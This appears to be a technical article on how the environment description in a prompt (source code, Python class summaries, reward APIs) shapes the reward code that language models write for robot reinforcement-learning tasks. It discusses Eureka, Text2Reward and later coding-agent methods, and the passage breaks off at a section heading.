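# How the environment description given to a language model shapes the reward code it writes

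## From a description of the environment to a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) describes it as a framework for agents that learn from experience to maximise a scalar reward. At every timestep, the agent senses its environment, acts, and receives a number indicating how good the step was. A reward function computes this number, and someone has to write that function. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% reported that the results were sub-optimal.

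Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to do much of the work of writing reward functions. A model can produce a reward function as a short Python program, called *reward code*. It works from its training data and the prompt, without direct access to the environment in which the agent will train. The *environment description* is the part of the prompt that states what the environment contains and how to refer to it. If the description leaves something out, the reward code can use it only if the model guesses correctly.

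### One cube, from sentence to score

A small task from ManiSkill2, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, illustrates the whole process. Its instruction is "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters." In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a reward for this task. They print an example of their prompt, GPT-4's code and the *expert reward*, the human-written reward that comes with the benchmark.

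The cube exists only in a *simulator*, a program that stores a physical situation as numbers and calculates how each action changes them. The numbers at any instant make up the *state*, and each quantity, such as the cube's position or the speed of a joint, is a *state variable*. An *action* in this task is a list of seven numbers between −1 and 1, most of which control how the gripper moves and turns. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action, implemented as a small neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward it collects.

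Two things go into the prompt: the task sentence and the environment description. Xie and colleagues write theirs as a set of Python classes. It lists two cubes, the cube's half-size of 0.02 metres, the position and orientation of the gripper, the positions and speeds of the joints, and a function that reports whether the gripper has grasped an object. The prompt adds some general advice, for instance that a manipulation reward usually combines the distance from gripper to object, the distance of the object from its goal, and a penalty on the robot's actions. Reduced to arithmetic, the code that GPT-4 wrote without a worked example to copy is

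$$R = -0.4\,d + 0.2\,g - 0.4\,|z-h| + 0.1\max(0,\,z-h) - 0.01\,\lVert a\rVert$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the cube, $g$ is 1 if the gripper holds the cube and 0 if not, $z$ is the height of the cube, $h$ is the goal height and $a$ is the action. This is a *dense reward*, which gives graded feedback at every step. With a sparse reward, the arm would receive a reward only after lifting the cube, which it would hardly ever do while moving at random early in training.

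Next the code has to run. Xie and colleagues send any error message back to GPT-4 and ask for a repair until the program executes, which in their experiments cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) is a benchmark that rebuilds fourteen published methods in one framework and has Claude Opus 5 write the rewards. It checks that the code parses, defines a function with the expected inputs, avoids forbidden symbols, and returns finite values for one simulator step within a minute. These checks catch broken programs, but they don't catch code that runs without errors and rewards the wrong behavior.

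A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on the reward. For ManiSkill2 tasks, this took Xie and colleagues between half an hour and ten hours. The last step is to judge the policy, which requires a measure of task success separate from the reward, called the *fitness function*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives its own cube example, in which the task is to hold a cube at a marked height for two seconds and a policy that succeeds in eight of ten attempts has a fitness of 0.8. Most methods then send the score and some training statistics back to the language model, ask for a better reward, and train another policy on it.

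### The reward design problem

The reward is separate from the fitness because it exists to teach the agent, and rewarding intermediate steps helps the agent learn. Those steps are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer cares about. For example, a gripper near the cube is a proxy for progress towards a lifted cube. *Reward hacking* occurs when the agent gets high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend, and the formula above leaves some room for it. Suppose $h$ is 0.2 metres. An arm that grips the cube but leaves it on the table receives about 0.128 per step (0.2 for the grasp, less 0.4 × 0.18 for the missing height). The maximum is 0.2 per step, for an arm that holds the cube with $z$ exactly at $h$. The arm that never lifts the cube therefore gets 64% of the maximum reward, but its fitness is zero.

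Ma and colleagues state the general problem in a form they take from earlier work by Singh and co-authors. A *reward design problem* is a tuple

$$P = \langle M, \mathcal{R}, \pi_M, F \rangle$$

in which $M = (S, A, T)$ is the world model, made up of the possible states $S$, the possible actions $A$ and the transition function $T$ that leads from one state to the next. $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of reward functions. The third entry stands for learning: an algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ takes a reward function $R$ and outputs a policy $\pi$ that optimises $R$ in the world $M$. $F$ is the fitness function, which gives any policy a single score. *STRIDE* (2025), which applies the same definition to humanoid robots, spells out a restriction on $F$: the designer can reach it only through policy queries, that is, by submitting a trained policy and getting a score back. The goal is a reward function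 $R$ whose policy $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ has the highest fitness.

In the version of this problem for language models, every component is code. The *reward generation problem* is to take a string $l$ that specifies the task and output reward code $R$ that maximises $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$. For the cube, $l$ is the instruction, $R$ is the five-term formula, $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the training run and $F$ is the success rate.

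*MLREF* (2026) still uses the reward design problem almost unchanged, and variations in other papers mostly concern $F$. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a person may supply the fitness function or the system may determine it automatically. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which trains an agent for a racing game, assumes the search has no access to $F$. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* maximises the expected value of $F$, which makes sense because two training runs on the same reward can produce different policies.

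None of these versions has a symbol for the environment description. The tuple includes $M$, but the language model gets a description of $M$ that somebody chose and probably shortened. Although the search is defined over every function of state and action, in practice it covers only those whose variables the model can name.

### Four sets of variables

One way to keep track of that gap is to write four lists for each task: the variables the simulator holds, those the description names (the *described* variables), those the reward code can read when it runs (the *callable* variables), and those the task needs. This is a bookkeeping device, not a published theory. The closest published idea is in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which treats a reward as a selection from the available states plus the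 operations it performs on them.

If all four lists agreed on everything relevant to the cube, the quality of the reward code would depend on the model's skill. The table shows what happens when two of the lists disagree. The rows on friction, the goal height and cube B are based on material that Xie and colleagues published, and the other rows are made up.

| Mismatch | Case with the cube | Likely result |
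|---|---|---|
| Held, not described | ManiSkill2 varies the friction, and the printed class summary has no name for it | The reward takes no account of a slippery cube |
| Held, not callable | The simulator computes the force on the fingers but never passes it to the reward function | No description, however good, makes the force usable |
| Described, not callable | The description lists the cube's mass, and the running program has no such attribute | The code crashes at the first step |
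| Callable, not described | `goal_height` exists at run time, and the printed class summary omits it | The code can use it only if the model guesses the name |
| Described, not needed | Cube B is in the description, and the task concerns only cube A | Usually harmless, unless the code measures the wrong cube |
| Needed, not described | The description leaves out the cube's position | The code pays for gripper height instead, and the arm raises an empty hand |
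| Needed, not callable | The task is to hold the cube for two seconds, and the code receives only the present instant | A cube tossed past the mark earns the same as a cube held there, for as long as it is up |
| Needed, not held | The task is to lift the cube without scratching it, and the simulator has no model of scratches | Only a proxy is possible, such as a limit on speed |

Only the crash is obvious right away. In every other row, the program runs and training goes ahead, and the first sign of trouble is a strange policy or a poor score several hours later.

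The goal-height row needs explaining because GPT-4's code does read `self.goal_height`. The expert reward uses the same name, so the variable evidently existed when the code ran. It is less clear how GPT-4 got the name. Xie and colleagues present the printed prompt as an example for ManiSkill2 tasks in general, so the copy used for Lift Cube may have had an extra line with the name. Or GPT-4 may have guessed it correctly.

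The lists also contain names but no explanation of what they mean. The simulator gives the position of the cube's centre, which is already 0.02 metres up when the cube rests on the table. Lifting the cube by 0.2 metres therefore means bringing its centre to 0.22, as the success condition in the expert reward requires. GPT-4's formula compares the centre's height with 0.2, even though the printed description included the cube's half-size. The formula's bonus for extra height doesn't fix this, because each metre above the goal adds 0.1 to the reward and subtracts 0.4. The reward peaks at 0.2, so a policy that maximised it exactly would hold the cube two centimetres too low and fail every time. Xie and colleagues attribute the weaker results of such code to its adding up the stages of the task instead of separating them with conditions, but the two-centimetre error may well matter too.

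The list of what the task needs is the hardest of the four to fill in. The expert reward counts a lift as a success only if the robot is also nearly still, with no joint moving faster than 0.2. The instruction doesn't include this condition, and GPT-4's code has no term for joint speed, although joint speeds were in the description. When Xie and colleagues added a worked example from a related task to the prompt, the new code did include the condition. Heng and colleagues point out that the person who writes the task description and the person who writes the success test may want different things. A good fitness score doesn't guarantee the behavior people want, either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes humanoid policies that score well on walking and crawling while flailing in ways that its human raters judged unnatural.

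All four lists concern what the reward uses, which need not match what the policy observes. The reward runs only during training, inside the simulator, where the cube's exact position is available as a variable. As Xie and colleagues put it, the reward "does not need to handle perception". The policy must also work after training, without the reward. When Xie and colleagues moved two related tasks, Pick Cube and Stack Cube, to a real arm, the policy received the joint values and the poses of the gripper and cubes, with the cube poses estimated using a depth camera and an image-segmentation model. A reward may therefore use quantities that the policy never receives. This is often useful, but if the reward depends on something the policy cannot observe, the agent cannot adjust its actions to it. Most methods fix the policy's inputs and search only for the reward. *Discovering Reinforcement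 Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the raw simulator state and searches for both together.

### Four forms of description

Designers have tried four main forms of environment description, which differ in how far people have abstracted the simulator for the language model. The least abstract is the simulator's source code, which Ma and colleagues use. The simulator's developers wrote this code to run the simulation, and a script trims it to the parts that define states and actions. The *class summary* of Xie and colleagues is more abstract, because experts who developed the environment write out its objects, attributes and functions as short Python classes. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) uses a still more abstract form, the *reward API*. Engineers write the reward terms, such as one for the gap between a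 robot's body height and a desired height, and the model only chooses the terms and fills in targets and weights. The most abstract form is plain text, in which someone who knows the system describes it in ordinary sentences, without code.

Source code is the most common form of environment description in recent comparisons. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods, of which four put the full source in the prompt and two use a Python summary.

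## Giving the model the simulator's source code

The program that runs a simulated task already specifies all of its state variables. Ma and colleagues include part of that program in the prompt, which they call *environment as context*. This is the first component of Eureka, their method for writing rewards with GPT-4. They argue that any reward is a function of the environment's state and action variables, so the code in the prompt only has to expose those variables, and nobody has to write a description for the model.

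### From source file to prompt

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a short extract of the source code, though they describe the code as raw and the caption of their overview figure calls it unmodified. They left out any reward code and ran a script that kept only the observation code, which assembles the numbers the policy will see. The script can find this code because tasks in Isaac Gym, the simulator they used, conventionally put it in a function named `compute_observations()` inside the environment's class.

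They give three reasons for trimming the code. The main one is cost, since longer prompts are more expensive. The second is that language models at the time had tight input limits, and the trimmed code for every task fitted within them. The third is portability. The extract should not "leak simulation internals", so that the same prompt can be expected to work with a new simulator. They don't present the script as protection against a model finding something useful in the internals, and the Humanoid example below suggests it wouldn't protect against that very well.

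The extract goes into the prompt with the benchmark's own task sentence and some general advice. GPT-4 is to return the total reward together with a dictionary of its separate components, which the search needs later. It may squash a component into a fixed range with an exponential, and must then give that component its own scale parameter. The last tip, which starts with "Most importantly", restricts the inputs of the reward function to attributes of the environment class, the variables with the prefix `self.`

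Cutting the source code down to the observation code also limits the described variables to roughly those in the policy's observation. The printed Humanoid extract, for example, omits the condition that ends an episode after a fall. GPT-4 can use this extract to reward an upright posture, but it cannot know how low the torso may sink before the simulator ends the episode.

### Names the reward can see but not use

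In the Humanoid task, a two-legged robot with 21 controls has to run as fast as possible. The extract that Ma and colleagues print for this task contains two functions. The first, a method of the environment class, refreshes the simulator's readings and passes them to the second, which calculates the 108 numbers of the observation and returns them with a few by-products.

This code contains two kinds of name. Attributes, such as `self.root_states`, belong to the environment object and remain available after the function finishes. Local names, such as `torso_position`, exist only while the second function runs. GPT-4 is given both kinds in the same extract, but only attributes will work as inputs to the reward. The extract shows 21 attributes that a reward could take as inputs, not counting two handles to the simulator itself.

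| Name in the extract | Kind | How the reward code can get the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| `root_states` | attribute | Directly |
| `torso_position` | local | Columns 0 to 2 of `root_states` |
| `velocity` | local | Columns 7 to 9 of `root_states` |
| `dof_force` | local | Under another name, `dof_force_tensor` |
| `sensor_force_torques` | local | Under another name, `vec_sensor_tensor` |
| `heading_proj` | local | Column 11 of `obs_buf`, found by counting through the line that assembles the observation |
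| `pitch` | local | By recalculating it from the orientation in `root_states` |
| `potentials`, `prev_potentials` | attributes | Directly |

The reward code can therefore get nearly all of the described quantities indirectly, even though it can't use the local names the extract gives them. Those names are still useful because they document `root_states`, which the reward code can use but which is just a row of thirteen unlabelled numbers for each robot. For example, only the line defining the local variable `velocity` shows in the extract that columns 7 to 9 hold the velocity.

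In the rewards that Ma and colleagues print, GPT-4 successfully extracted the quantities it needed from the simulator's state. One reward takes `root_states` as its input and uses column 7 as the forward velocity and column 2 as the height of the torso. This still involved some guesswork, because column 7 is the velocity along the first axis of the simulated world, and the extract doesn't specify that "forward" means that direction.

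If the reward code uses `torso_position` instead, it fails before training starts because the environment has no such attribute. Eureka guards against this by sampling 16 programs per round, and for every environment at least one program in the first round ran. If each sample fails independently with probability $q$, all 16 fail with probability $q^{16}$, which is about 3% even when $q$ is 0.8. Confusing names therefore do little more than waste some samples, but sampling does not give the same protection against a program that runs and reads the wrong column.

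Models newer than GPT-4 still have this problem. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own agent's code, and robot reward design is one of its test domains. The best agent it found there had changed its own prompt. The new prompt contains a list of available environment attributes, an instruction to use only those, and a warning in capitals that `env.torques` and `env.dt` do not exist. It even forbids code that first checks whether `torques` exists. In the Humanoid extract, however, `dt` (the length of a time step) is a valid attribute. A model that has read a lot of simulator code can produce many plausible names that are valid in one simulator but not in another.

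### What stays behind when the reward code is gone

The last row of the table needs a closer look. What follows is a reading of the printed code, and Ma and colleagues do not discuss the point. The Humanoid's observation code calculates a quantity called a potential,

$$\phi_t = -\frac{d_t}{\Delta t}$$

where $d_t$ is the horizontal distance from the torso to a target and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. The code also keeps the previous value. Subtracting one from the other gives

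$$\phi_t - \phi_{t-1} = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{\Delta t}$$

and this is the robot's speed towards the target. A robot that gets 5 centimetres closer in a sixtieth of a second scores 3, for 3 metres per second.

The fitness function for this task is `cur_dist - prev_dist`, which Ma and colleagues describe as forward velocity. The two measures are proportional as long as the target lies straight ahead. The reward `potentials - prev_potentials`, which only subtracts one callable attribute from another, would give the agent nearly the same number that the search uses to evaluate it.

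The line that assembles the 108-number observation leaves out both potentials, and the function returns them separately. The function probably calculates them because the expert reward needed them and its author found this a convenient place to do it. If so, deleting the reward function removed the formula but left its main input in the prompt.

In the printed examples, the leak apparently didn't help GPT-4. The Humanoid rewards from the main search use the velocity in column 7 of `root_states`. A set of rewards from a separate experiment with human feedback takes both potentials as inputs but doesn't use them. Any fair description of a running robot would include its velocity, so for this task the leak adds little information. It would matter more in a task whose progress measure is hard to construct. Before claiming that a model worked out such a measure for itself, researchers should check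 that the observation code doesn't calculate it.

The expert reward might also reach the model through its training data. Ma and colleagues argue against this by noting that both of their benchmarks appeared around or after GPT-4's knowledge cut-off in September 2021. They accept that many of the Isaac Gym tasks were familiar in reinforcement-learning research well before then, so they also measure the correlation between the Eureka reward and the expert reward across all the transitions from a training run. Most Eureka rewards that beat the expert reward correlate only weakly with it. One for opening a cabinet drawer has a correlation of −0.30 and one for turning an object in a robot hand has −0.26, and both outperform the expert reward.

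That is decent evidence against copying whole formulas, but weaker evidence against memory in general, because a model can draw on its training data for which variables matter to a task and still combine them in a new way. The correlations are also higher on the simpler tasks, which are the best covered in the literature. Memory would explain this pattern, but the pattern would be equally expected if easy tasks have only one sensible reward.

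In the human-feedback experiment, GPT-4's first reward function takes sixteen inputs, including `termination_height` and `death_cost`, which do not appear in the printed extract. Three of the others (`reset_buf`, `progress_buf` and `max_episode_length`) do appear in an expert reward that Ma and colleagues print for a different task. Either the prompt contained more code than the extract, perhaps the first line of the expert reward, or GPT-4 supplied the names from memory. Renaming the attributes and running the search again would help to tell the two apart, but they did not do this. The argument from dates no longer holds for models trained since 2023, because Ma and colleagues undertook to publish their prompts, environments and rewards, which may be in those models' training data.

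### The same kind of robot as an array of 376 numbers

Ma and colleagues also tried a Humanoid in MuJoCo, another physics simulator, where the observation code looks very different. The reward function receives one array of 376 numbers instead of named attributes, so GPT-4 has to write code that indexes the array. They kept the prompts the same, except that GPT-4 had to use a different array library.

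A long comment at the top of the code makes this workable. It contains a table with one row for each of the first 45 numbers, giving the body part, the joint and the unit. The other 331 come in four blocks, for masses and inertias, velocities, actuator forces and contact forces, and the comment gives only the shape of each block. The printed table has an error, numbering one angle of the right hip as element 19 when its place in the list is 10. Here too, "raw source code" is slightly inaccurate, because the comment is closer to a manual than to a program, and somebody seems to have added at least one line of it for Eureka, a note at the end explaining the shape of the array "passed to the reward function".

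This version has no potentials. The array also omits the torso's horizontal position, so a reward could not calculate the distance to a target. It does include the torso's velocity along the first axis, in row 22. The fitness function is again forward velocity, so this one labelled row covers most of what the task needs.

Eureka's reward scored 7.68, 30% higher than the official expert reward's 5.92. The method can therefore work with a second, much clumsier form of source code. The result covers only one task, and the simulator and the expert reward changed along with the description, so it does not establish which form is better.

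### What the search adds

Eureka seldom returns GPT-4's first attempt. In each run, GPT-4 writes five rounds of 16 reward programs, and after each round Eureka gives it the program with the highest fitness and asks for improvements. Ma and colleagues do five runs per task and report the best result from up to 400 candidate rewards.

Along with the best program, GPT-4 gets a *reward reflection*, which lists about ten values recorded during training for each reward component and for the task score. It comes with advice to rescale, rewrite or discard any component that hardly changes. In one printed example, a hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first reward used only the difference between the object's current and target orientations and scored 9.29. GPT-4 then added a penalty on fast spinning, using the object's angular velocity, and the score rose to 10.43. That variable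 came from the environment description, which had been in the prompt from the start.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks come from Isaac Gym and twenty from Bi-DexHands, in which two simulated hands do things like stack blocks or take the cap off a bottle. They report that Eureka outperforms the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised gain of 52%.

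Both numbers need a gloss. In the body of the paper, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the expert on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 others. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins. The 52% is an average of the score

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{\lvert \text{Human} - \text{Sparse} \rvert}$$

in which Sparse is the result of training directly on the fitness function and Human is the result of the expert reward. A score of 1 means parity with the expert. Ma and colleagues clip each task to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging, because a few tasks had enormous values. (The drawer reward mentioned above has an unclipped score of 11.98.)

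The experiments don't show whether the source code in the prompt produced this result. Ma and colleagues changed several parts of the method in turn but kept the same observation code in the prompt each time. Removing the component values from the feedback lowered the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%. Drawing 32 programs at once did worse than two rounds of 16. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the expert on most Isaac Gym tasks. None of these variants ran the same search with a class summary or a paragraph of text in place of the code. The comparison with Language to Rewards, which uses a fixed set of reward functions, changed both the description and the form of the output. The expert rewards, unlike the generated ones, were not selected from 400 candidates by the final metric, though the training settings were tuned to suit them.

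The most useful evidence is an experiment in which Ma and colleagues started the search from an expert reward. In one task, two hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, and the expert reward succeeded 11% of the time. After a single round, the best revision succeeded 91% of the time. It used the same thirteen inputs as the original: the positions of two handles, a spout and ten fingertips. Only the scales, weights and shape of the terms changed. In a throwing and catching task, the success rate rose from 33% to 64%, again with identical inputs. Ma and colleagues hypothesize that human designers mostly know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. They picked these two examples themselves, but in both, the variables were already sufficient and the whole gain came from changing how the reward used them.

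*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the environment fixed, and compares Eureka, using GPT-5, with a new method given the same instructions and computing budget. The new method divides the task into subtasks and gets feedback from a vision-language model that watches videos of the trained policy. On twelve tabletop tasks, both methods clearly beat the expert rewards. On four harder tasks with a humanoid robot, their success rates were comparable, but Eureka's policies followed the instructions less well. In one case, the robot threw a package that it should have pushed. The model could not tell from Eureka's numerical feedback whether a package that arrived had been thrown or pushed, and a better description of the environment would not have changed that.

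### What later systems let the model read

In Eureka (2023), a script chose which lines of the simulator's source code the model saw. Later systems have relaxed this restriction in different ways, and some include reward functions, which Ma and colleagues had removed. In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o a description of the environment with the observation and action spaces, Python functions for looking up information such as object positions and collisions, and some initial reward functions. Starting from an existing reward is sensible if the aim is a good policy, since Eureka also did better when it started from the expert's reward. However, the final reward is then no longer evidence that the model could pick out the right variables without help.

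*Agent^2* (2025) designs the agent's observations and actions before it designs the reward. Its reward prompt therefore contains the environment's code, the new observation code and the new action code. The model has to consult the observation code to understand the structure of the state. Because part of the environment description is machine-written, a mistake in the observation or action code can carry over into the reward.

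Coding agents take this approach furthest. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) replaces the fixed prompt with a folder of files and gives a language model a command line, file operations and a search tool. The folder contains the environment's code as read-only files, all the earlier reward programs with their scores, training curves and error messages, and the agent's own notes. In a typical round, the agent looks up the scores, inspects the training curves of the best reward so far, checks why a failed program crashed, and writes the next batch of reward programs. It cannot start a training run or change the record of results, because the evaluation is outside its control.

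The agent can also read the evaluation metric, which Li and colleagues deliberately include in the task specification along with the environment code. This departs from the reward design problem, which lets the designer access the metric only through policy queries. The potentials in the Humanoid code leaked similar information, but presumably by accident.

Whether seeing the metric's code makes the problem easy depends on the metric. Humanoid's fitness is a graded number at every step, so a copy of it is already a usable reward. On the ten Bi-DexHands tasks that Li and colleagues use, success is a yes-or-no condition on distances and orientations. When they trained policies directly on that condition, the average success rate was 1.4%. A language model can read from the metric which distances count and how small they have to be, but it still has to write a reward that guides the hands toward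 meeting the condition.

With a budget of 128 reward programs per task and the same language model (MiniMax-M2.7) for every method, the coding agent reached an average success rate of 91.8% on these ten tasks. Eureka was the best of the five older methods, with 79.2%. Li and colleagues report a gain of 29.9% over the average of those five, but the gain over Eureka alone is 16%. All the methods searched with a single training seed, so the smaller differences between them may not mean much. The largest difference is probably real. In a task where the hands pick up an object and put it in a bucket, the agent reached 98% and Eureka 53%.

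Li and colleagues again did not measure the description's effect separately. They tested seven reduced versions of their system, which removed the agent's notes or its record of past results, put a retrieval program between the agent and the files, switched off one half of the search schedule or the other, or used a stock coding agent without any of their framework. None of the seven hid the environment code or the metric, so how much the agent gained from reading the simulator remains unknown. Li and colleagues attribute the system's advantage to the agent's freedom to study its own failures. The results support that, since on every task, removing the record of past results hurt performance more than removing the notes.

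The agent consumed about 177,000 input tokens per reward program and Eureka about 3,900. Much of the difference must come from rereading the history, so it doesn't measure how much simulator code the agent opened. The 2023 argument about cost carries less weight here, because one training run on these tasks takes between 23 minutes and more than two hours of computing, and Li and colleagues treat that as the expense that matters. Access to the code is not enough by itself. They also ran the agent with other language models, and it gained almost nothing with one that lacked step-by-step reasoning. On most tasks, that model used up its budget without producing a reward that trained a working policy or beat the reference, although it had the same files, tools and instructions as the others.

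## Giving the model a summary written as Python classes

Text2Reward (Xie and colleagues) gives GPT-4 a summary of the environment written as Python classes instead of the simulator code. The person who writes the summary therefore decides which quantities to include, what to call them, and which facts about the scene the reward code can get with a single function call.

### From the scene to a variable

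A Python class is a template for one kind of object that defines its data (attributes) and its functions (methods). The prompt that Xie and colleagues published for ManiSkill2 has six classes.

| Class | What it stands for | Attributes | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| `BaseEnv` | The whole scene | Cube A, cube B, the half-size of a cube in metres, the robot | None |
| `PandaRobot` | The robot arm | Pose of the gripper, both fingers, positions and speeds of seven joints, openness of the gripper from 0 to 1 | `check_grasp` |
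| `ObjectPose` | A position and an orientation | Three coordinates, four numbers for the orientation | Inverse, conversion to a matrix |
| `RigidObject` | A solid thing, such as a cube | Pose, velocity, angular velocity | `check_static` |
| `LinkObject` | One part of a jointed thing, such as a handle | The same three, plus the position, speed and target position of its joint | Two that return points on its surface |
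| `ArticulateObject` | A whole jointed thing, such as a cabinet | The same three, plus the positions and speeds of all its joints | One that returns points on its surface |

Each line gives a name, a type and usually a comment. GPT-4 can follow the types from one class to the next. To find the height of cube A, it can see that `cubeA` is a `RigidObject`, that a `RigidObject` has a `pose`, and that a pose has a position `p` made of three numbers. The height is then `self.cubeA.pose.p[2]`. Only the choice of index 2 relies on convention, since the listing doesn't specify that the third coordinate points up. In Eureka's Humanoid task, by contrast, GPT-4 had to work out from nearby code that column 2 of an unlabelled row was the height of the torso.

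The difference is larger in MuJoCo, where Eureka's reward had to index an array of 376 numbers. Xie and colleagues also used two MuJoCo robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, but GPT-4's rewards for them contain names like `self.ant.torso.velocity_x`, which someone had already matched to the corresponding numbers.

Xie and colleagues prefer classes to a flat list or table of attributes, partly because classes are shorter. Both cubes share one definition, so a third cube would take one extra line, while a flat list would need a line for each of the cube's quantities. They also argue that the more abstract format lets them reuse a prompt across environments, that language models have seen a lot of Python in training, and that a Python prompt makes a Python reward easier to produce. These reasons are sensible, but they did not test GPT-4 with the same information in a flat list,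 so their experiments don't show whether the format itself helps.

The comments are also incomplete. The cube's half-size is in metres, but the listing omits the units for joint positions and the order of the four orientation numbers.

### Concepts that come ready-made

A method like `check_grasp` is less neutral than a state variable such as a position, because somebody has already decided what counts as a grasp. The listing doesn't include contact forces, so GPT-4 can't use them to write its own test. It can only call the method and adjust one setting, `max_angle`, which defaults to 85.

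The published listing doesn't explain that setting. *【Text2reward】human_feedback_exp.py提示词预览* (2025), an unsigned Chinese web post that reproduces a prompt from the project, includes a longer comment. According to the comment, a smaller `max_angle` allows a more casual grasp, and 30 is enough for a simple cube. This may be backwards, since a smaller maximum would presumably allow fewer grasps. GPT-4 can't check, because a class summary includes a method's signature but not its code.

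`check_static` similarly reduces an object's motion to yes or no, using a speed threshold that is not shown to the model. In its reward for Open Cabinet Door, GPT-4 gives 1.0 at every step in which the handle is static, even if the door is shut. The expert reward also rewards stillness, but only once the gripper is at the handle and the door has reached its target. Another term in GPT-4's reward grows with the door's position, so the agent still has a reason to open the door, but it loses the bonus at every step in which the door moves. Xie and colleagues nevertheless report that generated rewards for this task trained policies faster than the expert reward did.

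The methods that return surface points help with objects that have complicated shapes, such as a faucet or an office chair, where the distance from the gripper to the object's centre isn't much use. `get_world_pcd` returns a *point cloud*, a set of points on the surface of a part, in the coordinates of the simulated world. GPT-4 can then measure the distance from a finger to the nearest point of a handle in one line of code, as it does in its first Turn Faucet reward.

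Hopper's back flip shows what happens when the summary lacks a suitable method. GPT-4's reward code was meant to penalise the robot for touching the ground with anything except its foot. Hopper's observations contain positions and velocities but no contact readings, and the code doesn't test for contact. It instead subtracts 100 whenever the top of the robot is below 1.25 or either of two joint angles is negative. This is a crude proxy for contact, because a robot in mid-air can also meet the condition. The policy still learned to flip, but a method that reported ground contact would have made the proxy unnecessary.

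The prompt also gives general advice on reward design. It lists the standard components of a manipulation reward, as seen in the Lift Cube formula, and two optional ones for extra constraints on the object and on the robot. It also recommends staged rewards, written as nested conditions, and explains how to combine poses and orientations. The reposted prompt adds an instruction to measure distances with point clouds for jointed objects, so GPT-4's use of surface points may come partly from direct instruction.

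The task sentence also contains some of the environment description. For Turn Faucet and both cabinet tasks, it defines success as the part's `qpos` exceeding its target `qpos`. `qpos` is the code name for a joint's position, so whoever wrote the sentence must have seen the variables. The Stack Cube sentence requires that cube A be static and that the gripper not be grasping it, which match `check_static` and `check_grasp`. GPT-4's first Stack Cube reward tests both conditions. In Lift Cube, GPT-4 missed the stillness condition, which isn't in that task's sentence. This suggests that GPT-4 relies heavily on the sentence for the definition of success, even when the class summary contains every variable it needs.

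### Three rewards for lifting a cube

Xie and colleagues print three rewards for Lift Cube: GPT-4's *zero-shot* reward, written without a worked example; its *few-shot* reward, written with one example from another task; and the expert's reward. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the printed code for a goal height of 0.2 metres and a gripper exactly at the cube, and they leave out the penalty on actions. Since tanh rises from 0 towards 1, $1 - \tanh(5d)$ is 1 when the distance $d$ is zero and falls towards 0 as $d$ grows.

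| | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the cube | −0.4 × distance | 1 − tanh(5 × distance) | 1 − tanh(5 × distance) |
| Grasping it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Lifting it | −0.4 × remaining height, grasped or not | 1 − tanh(5 × remaining height), only if grasped | Fraction of the height reached, only if grasped |
| Robot nearly still | Not required | Required | Required |
| Penalty on actions | Yes | No | No |
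| Centre of the cube at the goal | 0.20 m | 0.22 m | 0.22 m |
| Best reward per step | 0.2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Gripping without lifting | 0.128 (64%) | 2.24 (45%) | 1.25 (56%) |

In the last row, the zero-shot reward gives 64% for this behavior and the expert's reward gives 56%, so the 64% is less of a weakness than it looks. Some of this is unavoidable because dense rewards give credit for partial progress.

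The action penalty may matter more. Lifting the cube all the way adds only 0.072 per step to the zero-shot reward, while moving at full strength in all seven action dimensions subtracts up to 0.026. The expert reward has no such penalty. GPT-4 was following the recipe, which lists action regularization as a standard component. It only partly followed the advice about stages, since its comments label the terms as stages 1 to 4 but the code adds them together.

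All three rewards read `self.goal_height`, which the published class listing lacks. GPT-4 probably didn't guess the name, although it did invent attributes in a few of the rewards that Xie and colleagues audited for errors. Its zero-shot rewards for other tasks also use names missing from the listing: `goal_position` in Pick Cube, `faucet` in Turn Faucet, `cabinet` in the cabinet tasks, and `chair` and `target_xy` in Push Chair. Each of these names appears in the expert reward for the same task, and it's hard to believe that GPT-4 guessed them all correctly, especially `target_xy`.

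The simplest explanation is that each task had its own version of `BaseEnv`, and that the published one belongs to Stack Cube. The prompt in *【Text2reward】human_feedback_exp.py提示词预览* supports this, since its task is Stack Cube and its `BaseEnv` has the same four attributes. GPT-4's zero-shot Lift Cube reward provides weaker evidence, because it sets `max_angle` to 30, a value absent from the published prompt but recommended for simple cubes in the reposted one. GPT-4 therefore probably saw the longer comments and `goal_height`. By the same reasoning, the Lift Cube prompt may not have listed cube B.

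If so, the two-centimetre error in the zero-shot reward arose because GPT-4 didn't combine the goal height with the cube's half-size, both of which it had.

### What a worked example adds

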